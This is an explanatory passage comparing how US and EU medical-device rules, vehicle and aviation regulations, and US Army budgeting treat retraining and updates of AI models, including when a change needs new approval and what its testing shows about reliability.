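In the United States, the company can release the first retraining without a new submission if it has an authorised plan that covers new scanners and the retrained model passes the agreed tests. Without such a plan, under the FDA's general guidance on software changes, a change usually doesn't need a new submission if it is made solely to return the device to its most recently cleared specification. The retraining could meet that condition if the specification already included this type of scanner. If the specification covered only older types, the company would be extending the model to new conditions and would have to judge whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

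The word "restore" is misleading here because, although the company got back to the 92% figure, the model had never achieved it on the new scanner. In engineering terms, the company widened the model's operating envelope.

Adding tumours is easier to classify. It changes the intended purpose under the AI Act, so the company needs a new conformity assessment, although under the Blue Guide it wouldn't have to repeat tests on aspects the change didn't affect. In the United States, the company would need a new submission, because a change control plan has to keep the device within its intended use.

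Neither decision establishes how reliable the model is. The company needs test results for that, and whether the model passes can depend on how many scans are tested. Suppose the company's plan requires it to show with 95% confidence that the retrained model finds at least 88% of bleeds on the new scanner. If the model finds the bleeds in 92 of 100 scans that have them, the 95% range runs from about 85% to 96%, so the model fails because the range extends below 88%. If it finds them in 460 of 500, which is also 92%, the range is about 89% to 94%, and the model passes.

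The plan should also set a separate standard for the older scanners, because gains on the new one could raise the overall score while results on the older ones got worse.

The update could even harm a system that nobody changed. In CERRE's hospital example, the surgical risk model passes its scores to a second system that monitors patients after surgery and sets off alarms sooner for those at high risk. When the risk model's company recalibrates the scores, "high-risk" no longer means quite the same thing, and the alarms may become less accurate. This can happen even if the recalibration is fully covered by the company's plan and the alarm company hasn't modified anything. Wang and Machida measured this kind of harm when a better distance model made a car detector worse. The AI Act's test applies to one system at a time, so it can easily miss such harm.

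### Cars, aircraft and army budgets

UN Regulation 156 governs vehicle software updates in the EU, Japan and other places where an authority approves a type of vehicle before sale. A carmaker must hold a certificate for how it manages updates. Before each release, it must check whether the update affects any system covered by the vehicle's approval or adds functions the vehicle didn't have when it was approved. If the approval no longer covers the updated vehicle, the carmaker must get an extension or a new approval. If an update fails during installation, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles without advance approval, and regulators mostly step in afterwards through investigations and recalls.

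Aviation regulators come closest to using reliability as the test. Under both US and EU rules, a change to an aircraft's design is "minor" only if it has no appreciable effect on weight, structural strength, reliability or certain other characteristics. Other changes are "major" and need closer review. A change can therefore be major because it improves reliability, not only because it reduces it.

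For learned components, aviation authorities have so far preferred models that stay fixed in service. A 2024 roadmap from the Federal Aviation Administration distinguishes "learned" AI, which finishes training before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing while it operates. In Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 1* (2017), the robotics professor Alan Winfield wrote that safety certification assumes the system will never change, so a system that learns invalidates its own certificate. A manufacturer can avoid this by freezing the weights, retraining on the ground and seeking approval for each new version. The FDA can also review the method of change along with a medical device, but this works only for changes the manufacturer can describe in advance.

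In *Acquiring Maintainable AI-Enabled Systems*, US Army officers Cruickshank and Kohtz (2023) treat retraining as maintenance, like changing a vehicle's oil. They describe it as running the same training steps on new data, which ideally changes the model's weights but not its code. They class monitoring and retraining as the equivalent of field-level maintenance, which soldiers can learn to do near where they use the equipment. Replacing the model is more like depot-level maintenance, the heavier work that specialists do less often.

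In *Planning for AI Sustainment*, Cruickshank and Kohtz (2024) estimate the upkeep costs of an imaginary system that recognises targets from a vehicle. At their contractor rates, a routine retraining takes 32 hours and costs $1,920 in labour, plus $4,800 to collect and label new images. The yearly renewal, which brings in an updated model and certifies it, takes 180 hours and costs $21,600. Over twenty years and nine brigades, they estimate that using contractors for everything would cost about $30.2 million, and that giving soldiers the routine work would save about $11.6 million. Their figures are illustrative, and their views aren't official policy.

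Some of what they call maintenance does more than restore an earlier level of performance. They say a model trained on city scenes must be retrained when a unit moves to the countryside, where the model may never have worked well. Nowlan and Heap probably wouldn't have called that maintenance. It still makes sense to budget for it as upkeep, because an army that pays only for the original model will soon have one that doesn't suit the places where it is fighting.

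### The assumptions behind each test

The criteria fit different views of where reliability comes from, but their drafters had other purposes and may not have held any of these views.

| Criterion | Main example | Closest view of reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the original training computation | EU threshold for modified general-purpose models | The original training matters most |
| Effect on risk or compliance | EU rules on substantial modification | Reliability belongs to the whole system |
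| Intended purpose | EU and FDA rules | A reliability claim holds only for a stated use |
| Description and testing in advance | FDA change control plans; Article 43(4) | The design includes the procedure for changing it |
| Any change to the approved model | Frozen models in aviation | Every change is a redesign |
| Change to weights but not code | Army retraining budgets | Design fixes the level and retraining maintains it |

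The risk criterion is more useful than the computation threshold for judging reliability because it can account for filters, prompts and human oversight. CERRE wants official guidance to cover all of these, including cases where a company changes who checks the model's answers but not the model itself.

Because regulators consider a system's intended purpose, its legal status can change independently of its reliability. If the retailer starts using its hiring model for promotions, it may need a new assessment even though the model ranks job applicants as well as before. Under an FDA plan, a medical company could halve the number of bleeds its model misses and still be selling the same authorised device.

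Legal tests can also influence which improvements companies make. Bird & Bird's *Navigating the interplay of MDR and AIA* explains that a medical device already on sale when the AI Act's high-risk duties begin will come under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The maker of an old model that misses 8% of bleeds could have a financial reason not to redesign it, even if a redesign would reduce misses to 4%. An FDA plan gives the maker a reason to improve the model, because the maker can release the improvements described in the plan without waiting for another decision.
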